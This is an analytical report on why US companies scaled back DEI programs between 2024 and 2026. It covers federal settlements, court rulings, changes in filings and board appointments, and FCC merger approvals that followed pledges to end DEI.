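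Deloitte followed in August, settling for $21.5 million. The department alleged that Deloitte's business units received monthly summaries tracking their "demographic goals" and that the firm judged partners partly on their contribution to those goals. Blum's group, which had filed its own claims against Deloitte, received $4.3 million, or 20% of the total, according to Claims Journal's *Deloitte Paying $21.5 Million to Settle Government Probe Over DEI* (2026). Accenture also settled. In November Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $22 million to the government and $7.5 million to more than 1,000 employees over a bonus program introduced in 2021 (Olson, *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5 million to settle federal claims*, 2026). Both Deloitte and Lockheed Martin denied discriminating and said they settled to avoid the cost and distraction of litigation.

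Companies promised representation goals and diversity-linked pay in 2020, and by 2026 the government was treating both as evidence of fraud. Baker McKenzie (2026) calls this a novel use of the False Claims Act, against policies the government had previously endorsed.

The allegations against IBM went back to January 2019, and those against Deloitte to 2017, according to the Justice Department's *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations* (2026). The department relied on an older promise in most federal contracts to treat workers "without regard to" race or sex. That wording comes from the 1965 order, since revoked by Trump, that also required affirmative action. A contractor could therefore face a claim for what it did years before anyone asked it to sign the new certification.

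A company could gain only limited legal protection by reversing, because ending a program stops new liability from building up but doesn't remove existing liability. IBM got credit for ending or modifying several of the practices at issue, but still paid a settlement of less than 0.03% of its 2024 revenue of about $63 billion. A company deciding in early 2025, however, had no settlements to go by and had to consider the worst case.

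The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, changed more slowly. In January 2025 Trump fired Jocelyn Samuels, a Democratic commissioner. The administration accused her of "radical" ideology, according to The Public's Radio. Her firing and other departures left the commission without the quorum it needed for major decisions until October. Its new chair, Andrea Lucas, still made challenging DEI programs a priority. In March 2025 the EEOC and the Justice Department published guidance warning that a company could break the law by restricting mentoring, training or employee groups by race or sex. In February 2026 the commission asked a court to make Nike hand over records on its diversity programs, and sued a Coca-Cola bottler over a networking event for women.

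These cases were few. Littler (2026), an employment law firm, counted about 97 substantive EEOC lawsuits of all kinds in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, plus at least a dozen actions to enforce subpoenas. That was similar to the year before and part of a longer decline. A typical large employer had a very small chance of facing an EEOC lawsuit over DEI in any given year.

State attorneys general split along party lines, so companies operating nationwide could find official support for either keeping or cutting their diversity programs. In July 2023, 13 Republican attorneys general warned the 100 largest US companies that racial preferences in hiring and contracting were illegal. Missouri sued IBM in 2024 and Starbucks in 2025 over their diversity policies. In February 2025, 16 Democratic attorneys general issued guidance saying that well-designed DEI programs remained lawful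 and helped employers avoid discrimination claims.

### What courts have held unlawful

The settlements described above did not resolve whether a bonus modifier or a diverse interview slate breaks the law, and the rulings are narrower than the allegations.

The clearest rule is that an employer may not make decisions about individual workers because of race or sex, even to become more diverse. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. In *Duvall v. Novant Health* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld a jury's finding that a hospital group had fired a white male executive because of his race and sex while trying to diversify its leadership. The jury had awarded him $10 million in punitive damages, which a legal cap reduced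 to $300,000. The court added that employers may run diversity programs as long as they don't carry them out by firing or demoting people because of race or sex.

Programs that exclude people by race also face serious legal risk, as the ruling against the Fearless Fund showed, although that ruling was preliminary and concerned grants rather than jobs. None of these decisions condemned wider recruiting, training open to all staff, publishing workforce data or taking part in an outside rating. Numerical goals are harder to classify. A goal that a company pursues by advertising jobs in more places is probably safe. But if managers lose part of their bonus for missing the goal, a worker who is passed over has a much stronger argument that race affected the decision.

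Lawsuits against the order itself have mostly concerned its vagueness and free speech. In February 2025 a federal judge in Maryland blocked the certification requirement and the measures against private companies. An appeals court let them take effect three weeks later, and in February 2026 it threw out the judge's injunction, reasoning that the certification, as written, requires contractors only to obey existing law. In April 2025 a judge in Chicago barred the Labor Department from enforcing the certification while a suit by Chicago Women in Trades, a nonprofit that trains women for construction jobs, went ahead. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a contractor can still argue that its own program was legal, but only after the government has accused it of fraud.

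### Legal risk, retaliation and activists

Many companies that reversed their diversity commitments in 2025 cited the law. But they might also have feared officials or activists, and these motives would lead to different behavior.

A company worried mainly about legal risk would change the practices that courts have ruled against and those most like them. It might open a restricted fellowship to everyone or stop tying bonuses to demographic targets, but it would keep its other diversity programs. It would also have started soon after the 2023 ruling, regardless of who was likely to win the election, and would have had little reason to announce the change.

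Fear of retaliation is different because officials can punish a company that has broken no law. They have wide discretion over mergers, contracts and investigations, and can use it against a company they dislike. *The Miscalculation of Corporate DEI Risk* (Fairfax and Martinez, 2026) reports that senior regulators openly warned that DEI commitments might count against companies in all three areas. The Federal Communications Commission did this in merger reviews. Trump also signed orders in the spring of 2025 that punished particular law firms, partly over their diversity practices, by restricting their access to federal buildings and threatening their clients' contracts. Four of the firms sued, and federal judges ruled for all four that year. Nine others made deals with the White House and together promised about $940 million in free legal work. If firms full of litigators would rather make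 deals than rely on a good case, other companies probably felt the same.

A company that fears retaliation will probably drop lawful programs along with legally doubtful ones, act after the election rather than after the court ruling, and make sure officials notice. It is also probably more likely to reverse its commitments when it needs something from the government.

Activist pressure is likely to fall hardest on consumer brands with conservative customers, and a company responding to it is likely to act within days or weeks of a campaign. Tractor Supply fits this pattern well. It was also trying to satisfy people who objected to its policies regardless of whether the policies were legal, so it had reason to withdraw from activities such as LGBTQ+ ratings and Pride events, which posed almost no legal risk.

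In practice, legal precaution and fear of attracting attention overlap, because officials choose whom to investigate. A company might delete the word "diversity" from its annual report, even though the order did not require it, so that the Justice Department would have no reason to look at its bonus plan. Activists could also get officials involved. Blum's group was paid for doing so, and Miller went from filing complaints against companies to a senior job in the White House.

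### Correcting a wrong or misjudging a risk

According to the administration, companies were breaking the law and stopped. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the order enforced "long-standing federal statutes" and called it the most important federal civil rights measure in decades. On this view, political pressure only made companies do what their lawyers should have advised earlier. This is right for some programs, since a company that reserved internships for certain races in 2021 was taking a legal risk even then.

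Legal compliance explains only some of the reversals, because leaving a voluntary rating index or ending donations to a community group does not correct a violation.

Fairfax and Martinez think companies misjudged the risk. They argue that dropping DEI programs also creates legal, reputational and workforce risks. In their view, boards have a duty to oversee serious risks but treated DEI as a passing political problem, both when they expanded it in 2020 and when they retreated. They see the ease of the reversals as evidence of a "governance failure" rather than caution. Lily Zheng, a consultant on fairness and inclusion, makes a similar point in *What the midterms could mean for workplace DEI programs* (Parisi, 2026), blaming fear for "unnecessary retreats" from work that companies could have defended in court.

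The court rulings are good evidence that many of the abandoned programs were defensible, but it is harder to show that abandoning them was a mistake. A board can decide quickly without being careless, and outsiders rarely know what it discussed. A company might also have correctly expected to win in court and still dropped its program because it had a merger awaiting approval or because three years of litigation would have cost more than the program was worth. Fairfax and Martinez's argument is strongest against companies that dropped lawful programs despite having little to fear from officials or customers.

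### What the 2026 elections changed

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *The Next Era of DEI* (Henderson, 2026) reports that by December 4 the Associated Press had counted 260 House seats for Democrats and 173 for Republicans, with two undecided, and a 56 to 44 Democratic majority in the Senate. Democratic Representative Ro Khanna declared, "DEI is back!" Arizona voters also rejected a measure to limit DEI programs in their state. Nationally, however, voters were frustrated over high prices, the Iran war and government corruption, according to MPR News (*Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*, 2026), and DEI was not the main issue.

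The new Congress, which convenes on January 3, 2027, can't easily undo Executive Order 14173. A repeal bill would normally need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats have 56 seats. Trump has promised to veto their legislation, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats are 11 short in the Senate and 30 short in the House. Congress could try to withhold money from the agencies, but the employment lawyer Brian Hartstein expects that to be difficult with a Republican in the White House, and he expects the administration and its nominees to keep setting the direction (Dunham, 2026, *A new Congress is coming. What does it mean for employers?*).

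Trump has picked a Justice Department lawyer for a vacant EEOC seat, which could secure a three-member Republican majority until at least 2029, according to Law360's *Trump Taps DOJ Lawyer To Serve On EEOC*. Democrats can block the appointment if the current Senate does not confirm the nominee before January.

Congress can also investigate companies. WilmerHale's *What Companies Need to Know to Prepare for the Next Congress* (2026) warns that committees tend to step in where they think the executive branch has stopped enforcing the law. A House committee could ask a chief executive under oath why the company ended a program and whether anyone in government had asked it to. That would be embarrassing and could reveal dealings the company had kept private. But Congress doesn't approve mergers or sign contracts, so for most companies its disapproval matters less than the administration's.

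Until January 2029, an employer may have to explain to Congress why it dropped its DEI programs or to the Justice Department why it kept them. The False Claims Act generally allows at least six years to bring a suit, so a certification a contractor signs in 2026 can still be challenged under the president elected in 2028.

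## Which companies reversed, which did not, and what they changed

The dates of the reversals are some evidence of what caused them, because a company that reversed its commitments before the November 2024 election may have anticipated the result but can't have been responding to it.

### The order of the reversals

*These Are the Companies That Rolled Back DEI Amid Trump Backlash* (Guynn, 2025) describes 37 companies that had cut back on DEI by December 2025. Axios' *Which companies are rolling back DEI and which are standing firm* covers many of the same companies. The table lists eleven of the best known, with the reason each gave.

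| Date | Company | What it ended | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the election** | | | |
| June 2024 | Tractor Supply | All DEI jobs and goals, data for the Corporate Equality Index, support for Pride festivals | Customers were disappointed |
| July 2024 | John Deere | Support for cultural awareness events, "socially motivated messages" in training | Feedback and customers' trust |
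| August 2024 | Harley-Davidson | Supplier spending goals, ties to the Human Rights Campaign | Divisive negativity on social media |
| August 2024 | Lowe's | Human Rights Campaign surveys, sponsorship of festivals and parades, separate employee groups | Keeping its policies lawful |
| August 2024 | Ford | Human Rights Campaign survey, targets for minority dealerships and suppliers | The "external and legal environment" |
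| **After the election** | | | |
| November 2024 | Walmart | Racial equity center, priority for suppliers by race or gender, Corporate Equality Index | Fostering belonging for everyone |
| December 2024 | Amazon | Some programs, which it did not name | The programs were "outdated" |
| January 2025 | McDonald's | Leadership diversity goals, supplier diversity program, outside surveys | The "shifting legal landscape" |
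| January 2025 | Meta | DEI team, representation goals, diverse interview slates, supplier program | The "legal and policy landscape" |
| January 2025 | Target | Three-year DEI goals, racial equity program, outside surveys | The programs were ending as planned |
| February 2025 | Google | Hiring targets for underrepresented groups | Rules for federal contractors |

The election can't have caused the first five reversals, because nobody knew the result in August. A company might have been betting on a Trump victory, but one that feared only a new administration could have waited about ten weeks for the result. Starbuck had campaigned against all five companies, which had many conservative customers. Harley-Davidson said it had not operated a DEI function since April 2024, two months before Starbuck's first campaign, so some of the retreat may have begun before activists got involved.

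Companies were also talking about diversity less by then. Use of terms such as "diversity" and "DEI" in public documents peaked in the first quarter of 2024, according to HR Brew's *As government pressure against DEI grows, companies go quiet* (2025). Axios found that mentions on earnings calls had dropped about 82% since the second quarter of 2021.

After the election, the retreat spread to companies that a boycott by conservative shoppers would hardly hurt. In February 2025, Accenture, BlackRock, Citigroup, Deloitte, Google and KPMG all dropped diversity goals or programs. Several cited federal policy. Accenture pointed to executive orders "with which we must comply," and Citigroup to new requirements for federal contractors. An executive at Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense contractor, told staff that its programs complied with the law but that "the definition of what's allowed is changing."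 The company closed its DEI department anyway, seemingly more out of fear of officials than to correct anything illegal.

Gravity Research, which advises companies on political risk, counted 40 companies that changed their DEI policies after the inauguration. Guynn reports that 85% of them attributed the change to the political and legal climate, while only 28% named the Trump administration. Companies have good reason to prefer the vaguer explanation because it offends fewer people.

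Walmart, Amazon, McDonald's and Meta scaled back their diversity commitments between the election and the inauguration, before Trump had signed any orders. McDonald's and Meta both cited the law, and Axios lists them among companies that relied on the 2023 ruling. But that ruling was about 18 months old by then, so the election better explains the timing, though Walmart had also been in talks with Starbuck.

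The dates suggest that activists and the 2023 ruling started the retreat and that the election made it faster and much broader. Some of the later companies would probably have reversed even if Trump had lost, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

Several companies also avoided openly breaking a promise by letting it expire. Walmart announced that it would not renew its five-year commitment to the racial equity center. BlackRock declined to renew workforce goals that ended in 2024. Target said its three-year goals were concluding on schedule and that it would still complete its $2 billion pledge to Black-owned businesses. Many of the promises made after George Floyd's murder were due to run out around the time the politics changed, so more companies reversed course than strictly broke their word.

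### How much companies changed their filings

Most counts of the retreat come from the annual reports and proxy statements that public companies file with securities regulators. *Evolving DEI Disclosure Practices in SEC Filings* (Goudy, Piens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the annual reports that 411 companies in the S&P 500 filed between January 1 and April 11, 2025. It found that 34% used "DEI" or a similar program name, down from 90% in 2024. But 78% still disclosed something about diversity, and 19% had removed the subject altogether. Many companies replaced paragraphs about specific programs with a short statement of values, such as a commitment to "a positive workplace culture."

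Banks and other financial companies were especially likely to revise their DEI material rather than remove it. About 74% of them revised it significantly, compared with 40% of the whole sample, and only 4% removed it.

*DEI in Transition* (Jones and Marchis-Mouren, 2025), written for the Conference Board, a business research group, studied 81 very large companies. These were the members of the S&P 100 that had filed annual reports in both 2024 and 2025 by July 14, 2025. Of these, 53% had materially changed how they presented DEI. A third had deleted the word "equity," and 16% had eliminated their separate DEI section. Changes were most common among technology companies (78%) and much less common among health care companies (31%).

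The size of the change depends heavily on what researchers count. The Conference Board's study found that 11% of the S&P 100 removed the acronym "DEI" completely, while ESG Dive reports from the same study that use of the acronym fell by 68% across the S&P 500. A company that went from ten mentions to one would affect the second figure but not the first. The law firm A&O Shearman found that 96% of the 100 largest companies used the word "diversity" when writing about their workforces in 2024, and 36% did in 2025, according to Governance Intelligence's *Use of the word 'diversity' in corporate disclosures drops sharply in 2025* (2026).

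Fewer companies gave up targets than changed their vocabulary. ESG Dive reports that 21% reduced or removed DEI metrics and targets. Changes to executive pay were more common. Goudy and colleagues looked at proxy statements that 71 Fortune 100 companies filed by May 9, 2025. Almost 60% of the companies had disclosed a link between pay and DEI in 2024. In 2025, 30% of the companies, about half of those with a link, removed or replaced it. Some substituted measures such as employee engagement or safety. Proxy statements describe the previous year's pay, and many boards had settled those terms in early 2024, so some of these decisions may also have come before the election.

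Companies dropped diversity criteria for directors even faster. The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing that they considered diversity when choosing board members fell from 48% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 12% in 2026, according to data from the analytics firm PeopleReturn in *Trump's diversity crackdown reverberates through US boardrooms* (Kerber, Flowers and Jessop, 2026). Human Resources Director (2026), in *U.S. boardrooms are rapidly dropping diversity rules*, gives a separate count by the data firm ESGAUGE, in which 61 of the S&P 100 had removed explicit diversity criteria since 2023.

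Companies also published less about who was already on their boards. Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025) reported that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing how many women directors they had fell from 91% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. Politics was only part of the reason, because in December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's board diversity rule, which had given companies a reason to disclose.

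The Human Rights Campaign's *Corporate Equality Index 2026* (2026) also lost much of its information. Fortune 500 companies cut the disclosures it tracks by 65% in 2026, according to People of Color in Tech, which cites the Human Rights Campaign Foundation. At least a dozen of the companies on Guynn's and Axios' lists withdrew from the index or from outside surveys in general. Withdrawing was an easy concession because a company can stop reporting its benefits for LGBTQ+ staff and still provide them.

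### Why surveys found much less change

In a 2026 survey by Catalyst, a nonprofit that works to advance women in business, and New York University's Meltzer Center, about 8 in 10 organizations said they remained committed to DEI. In EHS Today's *Most Companies Still Committed to DEI* (2026), Joy Ohm of Catalyst said that DEI "is not dying—it is evolving." Both sponsors support DEI, and organizations that share their view may have been more willing to answer.

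Guynn cites two surveys from 2025 with similar results. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and the women's group Lean In, 67% of companies said they placed a high priority on diversity, and 84% said the same of inclusion. In 2021, 90% had said so about diversity and inclusion together. Stated support had therefore fallen, but by far less than the use of "DEI" in filings. In a survey by the inclusion platform Paradigm, about 95% of companies still supported employee resource groups, which are associations for staff who share a background or interest.

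These surveys and the filings can both be accurate, though neither records who a company hired. A filing contains the words a company is willing to publish, which it can easily change. A survey records what someone says the organization intends or still does, usually without a strict definition of "committed," so a company that dropped its hiring goals but kept its employee groups and mentoring could honestly say it was still committed.

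A week before Trump's inauguration, Kabelka and Sost (2025) reported in *Anti-woke* that around 80% of companies in a Conference Board survey planned to maintain or increase their DEI resources over the next three years. By July, the Conference Board had found that more than half of the largest companies had changed how they described DEI in their filings. Some companies may have changed their plans after the executive orders, while others may have kept the budget under a different name.

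Benevity, which sells software for corporate giving and volunteering, surveyed 420 professionals in 2026 about their organizations' "purpose" work, a wider category than DEI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Corporate America's anti-woke retreat is reaching its limits*, reports that 78% said the work had continued as before, while 69% said their organizations had changed how they described it publicly. At large companies, only 57% said the work had continued as before, so the 78% figure probably understates the retreat at the kind of company that made the best-known promises of 2020.

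Some opponents of DEI also think that much of the substance survived. The 1792 Exchange, a conservative group, reviewed public information on the top 100 federal contractors in early 2026. It concluded that most had not changed their deeper practices, and that many still tied pay to diversity or required diverse interview slates, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *IBM's $17 million DEI settlement is a wakeup call for federal contractors*. The group wants stricter enforcement and so has a reason to find violations, just as Catalyst has a reason to find commitment. Their rough agreement is modest evidence that many programs continued after companies dropped the programs' names.

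The rise in reported board oversight of DEI is weak evidence that companies strengthened their commitments. ESG Dive reports that 79% of S&P 500 companies disclosed that a board committee oversees DEI, up from 72%. But Jones and Marchis-Mouren counted a rise from 56 to 60 companies, which implies that the percentages describe fewer than 80 companies rather than the whole index. Directors could also have been overseeing DEI as a legal risk.

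### Walmart's move to "Belonging"

Relabeling means changing a program's name or public description while leaving its content largely the same. Walmart did some relabeling and also made real cuts.

Within weeks of the election, Walmart renamed a section of its website from "Belonging, Diversity, Equity and Inclusion" to "Belonging," Kabelka and Sost report. Walmart told the Associated Press that it had been moving away from "DEI" in job titles and communications for a while. Its older documents partly support this, since the company announced its annual diversity report in June 2022 under the title *Belonging Begins With Us*, more than two years before Starbuck claimed credit for the change. Walmart still reports on the makeup of its workforce, in what it now calls a "Belonging Report," according to Walmart's *Our People*.

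Walmart's changes to its supplier policies and grants went further. It stopped giving suppliers priority based on race or gender and stopped using demographic data collection to decide who qualified for financing. It also let its commitment to the racial equity center expire. Black-owned suppliers and community groups that had counted on Walmart's money would notice these changes regardless of what its website said.

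For employees, the best test is whether hiring and promotion changed. In its 2022 announcement, Walmart reported that women made up 33.8% of its US officers and people of color 26.6%, each up about two percentage points in two years. A sustained fall below those levels would be much better evidence of a reversal than a new heading. However, officers are a small group, and their makeup would change slowly even if promotions changed a lot.

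Accounts from employees elsewhere describe both relabeling and cuts. *From Diverse Origins to a DEI Crisis* (De Souza Santos, Magalhaes et al., 2025) analyzed 59 Reddit posts by people who said they worked in software. Eleven described companies that had revised or renamed programs, often while continuing the work. One person wrote that their company still ran inclusivity and sensitivity training but no longer called it DEI. Another described an employer that disbanded its groups for women and LGBTQ+ staff so that it could sign a statement and keep its contracts. The sample is small and comes mostly from one forum for women in technology, so it shows that companies both relabeled and cut programs, but not how often.

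### Whether hiring changed

The best national source on hiring has no public data from after the election. Since 1966, the EEOC has required private employers with at least 100 employees, and contractors with at least 50, to report their workforce by race, sex and type of job. The reports typically cover more than 50 million workers. *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting* (Olson, 2026) reports that the latest public figures are for 2023. The agency has collected the 2024 data but not released it, and in July 2026 its commissioners voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the requirement.

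Companies' own disclosures don't fill the gap. Jones and Marchis-Mouren found that fewer companies published the share of women in management or in their whole workforce in 2025 than in 2024, although companies generally kept collecting the data. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that stopped publishing has become less diverse or only wants to avoid attention from the Justice Department.

Boards of directors are an exception, because companies must name their directors. The nonprofit 50/50 Women on Boards tracks the Russell 3000, an index that covers most US public companies. Its *2026 State of Board Leadership* (2026) gives the share of women among newly appointed directors and among all directors.

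| Year to June | Women among new directors | Women among all directors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41.0% | 28.0% |
| 2024 | 34.2% | 30.0% |
| 2025 | 29.1% | 30.1% |
| 2026 | 22.7% | 29.2% |

The share of new board seats going to women fell by about 7 percentage points in the two years before mid-2024, and by about 11 points in the next two. The decline began before the election and then sped up, which matches the dates of the corporate announcements. Because companies replace only a few directors each year, women's share of all seats barely changed until 2026, when women lost a net 102 seats.

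The largest companies show the same pattern. Kerber and colleagues report that women and racial minorities made up 40% of the 364 new independent directors at S&P 500 companies in the year to April 2026, down from 72% in 2021 and 2022 and the lowest share since 2014. Their share of all board seats fell only slightly, from a record 49.6% in 2024 and 2025 to 49.3%.

The figures by race for the Russell 3000 are less certain because they cover only directors who identify their own race. Among those directors, the share who were Black fell from 7.8% in 2024 to 7.0% in 2026, but some of the drop may come from a change in which directors chose to answer.

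Political pressure explains only part of the fall in appointments. Boards have been choosing more current and former chief executives, most of whom are white men. This group made up 37% of new S&P 500 directors in 2026. A recruiter told Kerber and colleagues that companies see these executives as well suited to complex conditions. Large investors and the firms that advise shareholders on how to vote had also stopped pressing boards to diversify. Still, the fall is steep and the number of appointments is large, which makes this the strongest evidence that the retreat changed who got jobs. The data cover only a few thousand very senior positions a year, and hiring at lower levels could have gone differently.

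### Companies that kept their programs

Costco is probably the clearest example of a large company that did not reverse. Its board unanimously opposed a shareholder proposal that questioned its diversity program, and argued that diverse employees and suppliers lead to more innovative merchandise. Apple also asked shareholders to reject a proposal to end its DEI efforts. Delta's chief legal officer told investors that DEI was critical to how the airline manages its staff. ESG Dive (2026) describes an August 2026 study that still counted all three among the companies that had kept their commitments, along with Cisco, Dollar Tree, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Pfizer.

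Much of the evidence for such lists comes from executives' public remarks in early 2025, which can quickly go out of date. *The Tech DEI Backlash* (Hyrynsalmi, Sánchez-Gordón et al., 2025) reviewed news and company statements about ten large software companies in February 2025 and placed IBM among three "champions" of DEI. IBM dissolved its diversity team before the end of the year. Axios listed Salesforce as a defender because of a comment by its chief executive, but the company dropped its diversity hiring targets in March 2025.

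Even the companies that kept their diversity commitments made some changes. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told shareholders that the company might have to adjust its policies as the law changed, and Apple is one of the 61 companies that removed diversity criteria for directors, by ESGAUGE's count. Delta's chief executive said the airline had "people initiatives" rather than DEI initiatives. Microsoft was unusual in keeping diversity language in its chief executive succession plans after five other companies had dropped theirs.

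The explanation with the best data for why some companies kept their commitments is that they depended less on federal decisions. McCarty and Steel (2026), in *The Political Economy of Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion*, found that federal contractors pulled back more than other companies in 2025. In the study ESG Dive describes, 51% of federal contractors had decreased their inclusion efforts. The formula introduced earlier predicts this, because the government's approval carries more weight for companies that sell to it. T-Mobile and Paramount, which ended programs while seeking approval for deals, also fit this explanation.

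But McCarty and Steel found that the retreat was broad, and concluded that larger political, legal and social forces were probably important too. Dependence on the federal government makes a reversal more likely but not certain. Microsoft and Cisco sell to the government, and Delta operates in a heavily regulated industry, yet all three publicly defended their policies.

Customers' politics are a plausible explanation for the reversals before the election, when activists concentrated on brands with conservative buyers. But Starbuck chose those companies because he expected them to give in, so their reversals are little guide to how other companies would have responded to the same pressure. Customers' politics also don't easily explain why Costco kept its commitments while Walmart and Target did not, since all three sell everyday goods to a broad public. Testing the explanation properly would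 require data on the politics of each company's customers, including at companies that activists left alone, and none of the studies described here has such data.

The idea that established diversity staff protected a company's programs has the least support. Tomaskovic-Devey and colleagues found that companies with well-connected DEI staff were more likely to make strong commitments in 2020, but that does not show they were more likely to keep them. IBM had supported diversity for decades and still dissolved its team. Parisi lists IBM, Target, Meta and Johnson & Johnson as companies that ended long-standing equality initiatives. DEI staff may resist a reversal, but executives can close their department, as they did at Boeing and Booz Allen Hamilton.

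McCarty and Steel's findings on how DEI commitments arose suggest two further explanations for why some companies reversed and others did not. The political ideology of a company's leaders strongly and persistently predicted its commitments. So did ownership by the "Big Three" asset managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street), at least while they openly supported DEI. By 2025, BlackRock and Vanguard had dropped their formal diversity targets for boards. Companies whose leaders had only been following their largest shareholders would then have had one less reason to keep their commitments, while companies whose leaders believed in the policy might have kept them anyway. This is plausible but not established, because the findings are about which companies made commitments in the first place.

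### Whether companies returned after the 2026 midterms

A month after Democrats won Congress, no large company appears to have publicly restored a diversity commitment it had dropped. *After Democrats' midterm wins, some hope attacks on DEI will ease* (Florido, 2026) describes hopes for a change. The experts Parisi interviewed three days after the vote expected employers to be cautious. Zheng, a consultant, warned that guilt could lead executives to restart programs with only "shallow commitment," and recommended that they first review pay, hiring and promotions.

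Companies have little reason to restore their diversity goals soon, since doing so under the same administration would carry much the same legal risk as keeping them did in 2025. A company that restored a goal now would also be reversing itself for the second time in about two years. The officials it had tried to please might be annoyed before the customers and staff it had lost came back.

Public opinion may be moving in favor of DEI. Parisi cites a poll by the research firm NxtLevel in which 59% of American adults said DEI in business was a good thing, up 10 points from 2025. A company could respond by quietly rebuilding programs under another name, and the public would have little way of knowing. The annual reports due in early 2027 will be the first large set since the midterms, but they will mostly show whether companies have gone back to using the diversity terms they dropped.

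## Government approvals granted after companies ended diversity programs

The clearest cases of a company ending diversity programs and then receiving an official favor all involve the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, and a company that buys another in these industries usually needs the FCC's consent to take over its licenses. The FCC may consent only if it finds that the transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity." This standard is broad, and the buyer has to prove that the transfer meets it, so the agency has a lot of discretion. Trump made Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, its chairman in January 2025.

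### Verizon's purchase of Frontier

In September 2024, Verizon agreed to buy Frontier, which provides phone and internet service in 25 states, in a deal worth $20 billion including debt. The FCC accepted the application on November 8 and invited comments. Nobody filed comments opposing the deal.

On February 27, 2025, Carr wrote to Verizon's chief executive, Hans Vestberg, to complain of an "apparent lack of progress" in ending DEI. The letter is an exhibit to a Verizon lawyer's later testimony in California (Reyes, 2025, *Second Supplemental Testimony of Rudolph M. Reyes*). Carr cited statements on Verizon's website, training materials that the conservative activist Christopher Rufo had written about in 2021, and a news report that the company was using its support for DEI to attract recruits. He did not mention any lawsuit or any worker whom Verizon had treated unfairly. He asked Verizon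 to respond through the FCC staff working on its pending deals, including its merger, since they knew the company best.

Three weeks later, Carr made the connection public, telling Bloomberg Government that companies that wanted FCC approval should "get busy ending any sort of their invidious forms of DEI discrimination" (*FCC’s Carr Threatens to Block M&A for Companies With DEI*, 2025). He named the pending deals of Verizon, T-Mobile and Paramount. He also said that Starbuck, the activist behind the 2024 social media campaigns, could help the FCC catch companies that had only renamed their programs.

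Verizon's chief legal officer, Vandana Venkatesh, replied on May 15 that Verizon would have no DEI team and no goals for workforce diversity or for spending with diverse suppliers. It had removed diversity measures from its bonus plan and would leave outside surveys and delete "DEI" from its training materials and websites. Employee groups would continue, open to everyone. Venkatesh wrote that Verizon was making the changes "not just in name" but "in substance," which addressed Carr's worry about relabeling. Verizon also promised to tell its employees about the changes and send the FCC confirmation that it had done so.

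The FCC approved the deal the next day.

### How much Verizon's pledge counted

The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) approved the deal and discussed the pledge in its section on public benefits. The agency accepted the pledge as "firm and definite" and expected the changes to "prevent DEI discrimination in the post-transaction company."

The discussion of diversity programs takes up one paragraph of a long order that is mostly about competition and fiber networks. Staff found that about 97% of the locations where Frontier competed with Verizon's home wireless service had at least one other high-speed provider. They found no likely harm from the merger and concluded that Verizon would invest more in the network than Frontier, which had no funding for further expansion. These findings would normally be enough to approve a merger that nobody had formally opposed.

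The FCC was stricter about whether another employment issue was related to the merger. The Communications Workers of America, a union, asked it to make Verizon hire more in-house staff and use fewer subcontractors. The FCC refused, partly because the problem had existed before the merger and so was not related to it, though the same was true of Verizon's diversity policies. One difference is that Verizon offered its diversity pledge, while the union wanted the FCC to impose a condition. But Verizon made the offer after the FCC's chairman had threatened to block deals over diversity programs.

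In June 2025, Rudolph Reyes, a Verizon deputy general counsel, told California's utility regulator that the company had changed its diversity policies in response to federal policy and the FCC's inquiry, and that its commitments were "material to the FCC's approval." He also testified that Verizon did not believe its earlier policies were discriminatory. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because companies rarely say under questioning that they changed a policy they thought was lawful. But Verizon also had a reason to emphasize its commitments to the FCC. California sets utilities goals for buying from businesses owned by women, minorities, disabled veterans and LGBT people, and Verizon did not want the state to impose conditions that conflicted with those commitments.

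Ending its diversity programs pleased some officials but caused Verizon some trouble in California. A judge at the state's Public Utilities Commission wanted the company to set diversity goals (Broadband Breakfast, *California Public Utilities Judge Seeks Diversity Goals in Verizon Merger*). Commissioner John Reynolds said that ending the programs was "a harm to California's interests" (Broadband Breakfast, *California Public Utilities Commission Approves Verizon-Frontier Merger*). The commission still approved the merger with Frontier in January 2026, with enforceable conditions.

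### The deals that followed the same pattern

T-Mobile had done something similar before Verizon, and other companies followed.

| Deal | What the company told the FCC it would change | Date of pledge | Date of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile and Lumos | "Changes and clarifications" to DEI policies | March 27, 2025 | March 28, 2025 |
| Verizon and Frontier | DEI team, goals, bonus measures, surveys | May 15, 2025 | May 16, 2025 |
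| T-Mobile and UScellular | All DEI roles and teams, references to DEI | July 8, 2025 | July 11, 2025 |
| Skydance and Paramount | DEI initiatives | July 22, 2025 | July 24, 2025 |
| Charter and Cox | Workforce diversity targets, inclusive leadership training | February 26, 2026 | February 27, 2026 |

T-Mobile announced limited concessions in March, before its purchase of Lumos, a fiber company, was approved. It went much further in a July letter, when it needed approval to buy most of UScellular's wireless business for $4.4 billion. Morse (2025) reported in *The anti-DEI movement has a new ally* that Carr called the July letter a "good step forward" for nondiscrimination and the public interest.

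An early reversal did not bring Paramount, which owns CBS, a quick approval. In February 2025 it stopped setting numerical hiring goals by race, ethnicity and sex, while its $8 billion merger with the film producer Skydance was pending. The FCC was also investigating a complaint that CBS News had distorted an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. The FCC approved the merger only in July, after Skydance had promised to end DEI initiatives, provide "unbiased" news coverage and invest in local programming, according to TV Technology's *FCC Approves $8 Billion Skydance-Paramount Merger*. Carr praised the DEI commitments, but the administration probably cared at least as much about the news coverage, so this case is weaker evidence about DEI than Verizon's.

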